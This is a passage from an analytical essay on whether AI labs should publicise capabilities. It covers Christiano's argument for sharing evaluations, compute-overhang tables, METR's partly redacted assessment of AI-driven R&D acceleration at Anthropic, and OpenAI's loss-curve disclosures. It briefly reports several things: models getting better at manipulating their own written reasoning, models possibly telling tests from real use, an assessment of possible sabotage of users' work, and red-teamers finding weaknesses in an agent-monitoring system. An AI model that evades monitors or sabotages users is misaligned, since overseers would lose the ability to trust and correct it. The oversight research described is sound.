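Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be driven by fear of a race or by profit, and that either kind of lab has a 90 percent chance of hiding its training methods. Seeing the lab hide them leaves the odds at 50/50. A decision that loses money would be stronger evidence of fear, because a lab interested only in profit would be unlikely to make it.

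Now suppose the lab has a promising product ready and doesn't launch it. A lab that fears a race might do this 60 percent of the time, and a lab driven by profit only 10 percent of the time. After seeing the delay, the observer should put the chance that fear of a race drives the lab at

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.1} \approx 86\%$$

However, a loss is evidence of a lab's motives only if the lab expected it, and CSET warns that signals can be costly by accident. The anger over Fable 5 damaged Anthropic's reputation, but the company doesn't seem to have seen it coming, so the damage doesn't show that it was willing to suffer for a principle. The harm it could foresee was annoying the customers behind 0.03 percent of its traffic, and in return its rivals would work more slowly. Claude's delay in 2022 is much stronger evidence that the company would accept a loss on principle.

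Knowing that a lab sacrificed something by delaying a release also isn't enough to tell why it delayed. Google held back its chatbots too, and by Brin's account it was afraid of what they might say. An outsider in 2022 who knew about both delays might have concluded that neither company cared only about quick profits, but would have needed to read what people wrote at the time to learn that Google feared embarrassment while the other company feared a race.

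### Memories and documents

Much of the evidence that Anthropic feared a race in 2022 comes from interviews given years later, when hindsight could have distorted even honest people's memories. Someone who had worried about five things might recall only the one that came true, and a company's interests can change in the meantime.

OpenAI has had a public dispute of this kind about GPT-2. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" in the way its blog post about safety described the model's cautious launch in 2019. He thought the post nudged OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Readers can check both sides' accounts against the original announcement, in which OpenAI admitted its doubts about the cautious launch.

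Documents can mislead as well. Companies write public announcements to make a good impression, and private messages often become public as excerpts chosen by someone trying to win a case, as Sutskever's 2016 email did. The best evidence would be a complete private message written before anyone knew the outcome.

Nobody has published such a message about Claude. But Anthropic's employees argued on Slack in 2022 about whether to release it, and if the company kept those messages, they would show whether people were worried about a race before it began.

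## What did the silence cost people outside the labs?

By September 2022, Anthropic had a working chatbot and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, but hardly anyone outside the two companies knew about either. A government adviser assessing AI's abilities that autumn would have tried GPT-3.5 and underestimated how far the technology had come.

People outside the labs can't prepare for what they don't know about. Regulators need some idea of what models can do before they can write rules for them, and safety researchers need to know which dangers to study. If labs stay silent, knowledge of the risks stays mostly with the people who profit from taking them.

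Silence can also leave people who support it unprepared. In 2023, hobbyists began building agents, programs that run a language model repeatedly so that it can carry out a long task. One forum writer recalled that some safety researchers had expected this, but many others were surprised. The writer worried that secrecy about hazardous information could leave safety researchers behind while people building more capable AI discussed everything freely, but still thought the secrecy was mostly worth keeping.

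Nobody has measured what people outside the labs lost because of the silence. Most of the labs' delays lasted only months, and a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI announced in 2018 that the largest training runs were growing about tenfold a year, and few people did anything about it.

### Christiano's case for sharing

In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that sharing what existing models can and can't do makes powerful AI significantly less risky, even if it attracts more investment. He was writing at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities and had to decide how much to publish. He favored sharing test tasks, results, descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses, and minor design details that are hard to separate from the results. His list didn't include training methods.

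Christiano argued first that it is dangerous not to know what models can do. Developers who underestimate a model will spend too little on precautions, such as guarding its weights against theft. Even a careful developer may wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond mostly to evidence of dangerous abilities, and good evidence makes reckless policies harder to defend. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

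He then reasoned that published results mainly inform people who don't work with language models every day, because those who do already have a good sense of what the models can do. The developers most eager to scale were already short of chips, money and trained staff, so a few more enthusiasts wouldn't speed them up much.

Christiano also doubted that many ideas depend on one publication. For example, within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's staff had discussed the idea before they trained GPT-3. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

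He next argued that faster progress now can mean slower progress later, because it uses up an overhang. He was also fairly relaxed about speeding up agents in particular. An agent works through steps people can read, while a larger model does more of its work internally, so he thought agents were a safer way to reach the same level of ability.

Finally, he denied that silence is the cautious default. If poor public understanding could itself lead to catastrophe, a lab has to estimate the harm from staying quiet as well as the harm from speaking.

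Much of this argument depends on the date. After ChatGPT, it was reasonable to say that the enthusiasts were already spending as fast as they usefully could. In 2019 almost nobody was spending at that rate, and a publication might have persuaded a company to start. We therefore can't use Christiano's estimate of 5 to 10 to decide whether OpenAI should have publicised scaling before GPT-3.

The overhang argument applies better to the earlier period. Christiano suggested that the world would be safer if somebody had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more, but worse, computers. Further progress would then have been so expensive that it would have been slower and easier to regulate. He was less sure about speeding up AI in 2023, and thought it would do more harm than good.

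### How an overhang takes back the time

Christiano estimated that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, because developers would already have made the easy improvements by the time large investments arrived. He considered anything from 0 to 0.9 of a day reasonable.

The world would lose a day now and gain half a day when AI is more advanced. He thought a later day was probably worth about twice as much for technical safety work, since more researchers would be working on the problem and they could study more realistic failures. On those figures the trade is even, since half a day later is worth one day now. If the world gained 0.9 of a day instead, that would be worth 1.8 days now, and if it gained nothing, the day would be lost.

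An example with invented numbers shows how the same thing could happen with scaling. Suppose the largest training run uses 1 unit of compute, and the world's chips set a limit of 100. Chip makers double this limit every year. Once companies believe in scaling, they make their largest run ten times bigger each year until they reach the limit. The table compares speaking now with staying silent for two years.

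| Year | Labs speak now | Two years of silence, limit rises anyway | Two years of silence, limit rises only with AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 800 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 1,600 |

If the limit rises anyway, two years of silence delays a 100-unit model by two years but doesn't delay a 6,400-unit model at all. Society then has only two years to get used to the models between those sizes, instead of the four it would have if the labs spoke now. Someone who thinks the danger begins at 6,400 units should prefer that the labs speak.

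The argument fails in the case shown in the last column, where the limit starts rising only when companies begin spending heavily on AI. Their orders pay for the new chip factories, and their salaries attract the engineers. Staying quiet then delays every model by two years, including the 6,400-unit model, which arrives in year 8, and none of the time gained is lost later.

Christiano knew of the claim that early investment builds momentum, but he thought that both theory and the previous decade of AI suggested the opposite. He expected a later slowdown to offset early gains only in areas that had received little investment, because speeding up every part of AI development by a day would bring powerful AI a day closer with nothing to offset it. He estimated that producing more and better chips sooner also speeds up later progress.

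The real world has probably moved from the middle column towards the last. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez pointed out that the largest training runs cost far less than the world spent on hardware. That gap was a large overhang, and it would have grown whatever the labs told people. By February 2026, Anthropic was warning that its own orders for computing power could lead suppliers to build more.

The argument also fails if AI helps to build better AI. An earlier model then brings the next one forward too, so speeding up by a day now could mean losing more than a day in the end. One reader of Christiano's post pointed out that he assumed the next jump in ability wouldn't be the fatal one. If it were, any time gained afterward would be useless.

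### What the critics said

The main dispute in the comments on Christiano's post was about agents. One critic expected developers to train them by rewarding good results on long, complicated tasks, which would make them hard to inspect. The critic also hadn't seen convincing evidence that splitting a problem into parts worked better than writing a good prompt. Christiano replied that models already did much better when they reasoned in sentences as a person would, and he was happy to bet that this advantage would grow. He also edited his post to clarify that he was mainly defending a better understanding of agents.

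Both were partly right. Models that reason in writing became central to progress, but developers trained them through reinforcement learning, much as the critic expected. The readable steps have also become a weaker safeguard. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September 2026 that models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and getting smarter even without writing it out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

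This weakens Christiano's reason for being relaxed about agents, but not the rest of his argument. Another commenter, who was much less sure than Christiano about speeding up agents, still supported publishing test results because of what they teach outsiders. Christiano agreed that either reason was enough, and that he should perhaps have put the second one first.

Others worried that labs might compete for the best score on a published test, so one commenter proposed publishing only the highest score on each task, without naming the model. Someone replied that ARC Evals had published the number of agents that completed each task, which also made models harder to compare. Another commenter thought it was clearly good to test an agent that hobbyists were about to build anyway, but that a tester who built a much better one might invent something new. Nobody can be sure before a test which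 of these will happen.

### What METR couldn't publish

ARC Evals became an independent nonprofit called METR in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Three years later it faced a more acute version of the same problem. By then it was widely known that scaling worked, and the sensitive question was how much AI was speeding up its own development.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a study METR carried out at Anthropic between August and October 2026. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

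METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could tell readers when something had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

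Readers could test released models themselves, but those models' scores were weak evidence that progress was accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The acceleration became clear only when METR added Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders couldn't test.

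Readers could also see how much the headline figure depended on METR's choices. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace under different analyses of the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises two explanations METR offered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other labs. Outsiders had little evidence for choosing between them.

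The future pace was even harder to check. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so a legislator couldn't ask an independent expert whether METR had overlooked one. METR did include a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers knew roughly what was missing.

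The redactions mattered more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR said that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were confident about how to combine them. More readers might have noticed a mistake or found a better explanation, but only a few people saw the evidence.

Anthropic's reason is partly convincing, because details of what made its training more effective could save a rival months. It is less convincing for some of what the public didn't learn. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the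 true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

Knowing the number 1.97 doesn't help a rival build anything, but a government deciding how urgently to act learns more from "just below 2, and possibly above" than from "not yet 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

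Informed outsiders had guessed too low. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Secrecy was only part of the reason, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in its safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks before METR's assessment came out.

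### What OpenAI published

OpenAI was more open about the same subject. On 6 September 2026, it published measurements of how its researchers used AI agents, which The Next Web summarised. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

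OpenAI also reported limits to this automation. Agents did very little high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

In August, OpenAI moved its new model, GPT-6 Astra, into a more secure environment because the model might have had critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the company gave models of that class 59.2 percent fewer chips, but it used more chips for other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the reduction. That last figure was particularly useful to anyone designing regulation, because a regulator who restricted one dangerous model might hardly slow the company as a whole. Outsiders couldn't have learned this by testing OpenAI's products.

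OpenAI said that it and its rivals should eventually be required to publish such measurements. In an essay released the same day, Pachocki called on regulators to make labs publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

Requiring every lab to publish answers a common objection to transparency. In another online discussion, one participant expected that releasing internal measurements, giving outsiders access to models and letting employees talk freely would speed up rivals a lot, by pointing them to the right research and helping them raise very large investments. Someone replied that no company would want to do this alone, but that a rule should be judged by its effect on all of them. If every lab has to publish, none loses its position by being honest. Such a rule could still attract new competitors, and labs in countries without it could read what others published without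 releasing anything themselves.

In November, OpenAI released figures closer to the original secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own computer code after pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but he considered it more urgent to establish shared safety measures.

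Outsiders used the figures almost immediately. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The machine learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the first information from a closed lab supporting the view that pretraining was still improving. People outside the labs had been arguing about this without the data that would have helped settle it.

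The data also let people disagree with OpenAI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ord suspected the curve's shape might come from how OpenAI took the measurements. OpenAI admitted that its code sample was small. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart, so the measure misses most of what OpenAI gained from later stages of training. Readers could not raise doubts like these about evidence that was shown to METR but not to them.

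On 4 December Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in response to another lab's disclosure within the previous two weeks. Neither lab explained how it trained its models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that labs rarely share such data.

Both scientists wanted to use the numbers to slow AI down. Pachocki proposed that each lab commit to limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan saw drawbacks in using loss this way, including that it ignores reinforcement learning, but he was eager to work on shared measures. Labs can't keep to a common limit if they won't tell anyone how close they are to it. People who argue for silence treat information mainly as a cause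 of racing, but competitors also need it to agree on a slower pace.

### Telling some people, or telling part of it

A lab that doesn't want to publish everything can still brief governments in confidence, give outside evaluators access, or publish what a model can do without explaining how it was made. These options keep different kinds of information from competitors.

| Option | That the approach works | How to do it | How far ahead the lab is |
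|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential government briefing | Protected unless it leaks | Protected unless it leaks | Protected unless it leaks |
| Outside evaluator | Mostly revealed | Protected by redactions | Partly revealed |
| Publishing abilities only | Revealed | Protected | Revealed, unless several labs' results are combined |

A confidential briefing reveals the least to rival companies but informs the fewest people. Officials without technical staff have to rely on the lab's account, and independent researchers can't correct it. A lab that briefs voluntarily can also leave things out. The journalist Kelsey Piper therefore suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed that legislators should want to see METR's full assessment.

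Briefings can start a race too, because a government may decide to compete. A confidential British briefing helped persuade the United States to build an atomic bomb.

Outside evaluators can test a lab's claims without passing its methods to competitors, and they can disagree with the lab in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research and found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion, partly because it had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. Evaluators can also help a lab fix problems. That October, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, a safety research group, reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents after attacking it for three weeks.

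The arrangement works best when there are few redactions and the evaluator can vouch for them. In March 2026, METR (2026) checked five redactions in an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. Anthropic had made four of them to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought the intellectual property labels were appropriate overall, although one passage was only commercially sensitive. Readers could therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic wasn't using the redactions to hide bad news. Readers get much less reassurance when most of the key evidence is missing, as in November, because they have to rely on the evaluator's judgement instead.

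Publishing what a model can do but not how it was made is closest to what Christiano recommended. It gives the public and safety researchers the most information, but it keeps only the methods secret. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 when it published the exam results and hid the model's size. Impressive results also persuade new competitors to start, so a lab that feared a race in 2019 had good reason to avoid this option. By 2026 most companies that could afford to compete were already doing so, and publishing more results would have persuaded far fewer newcomers.

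Combining results from several labs would protect more. If an evaluator published only the best score on each task, as the commenter on Christiano's post suggested, governments would learn what AI can do without learning which company was ahead. Each lab could still compare its own scores with the published ones, so the leader could often tell that it was ahead, and the others would learn how far behind they were. METR couldn't have used this method for its assessment of Anthropic, because that assessment was about the pace of a single company.
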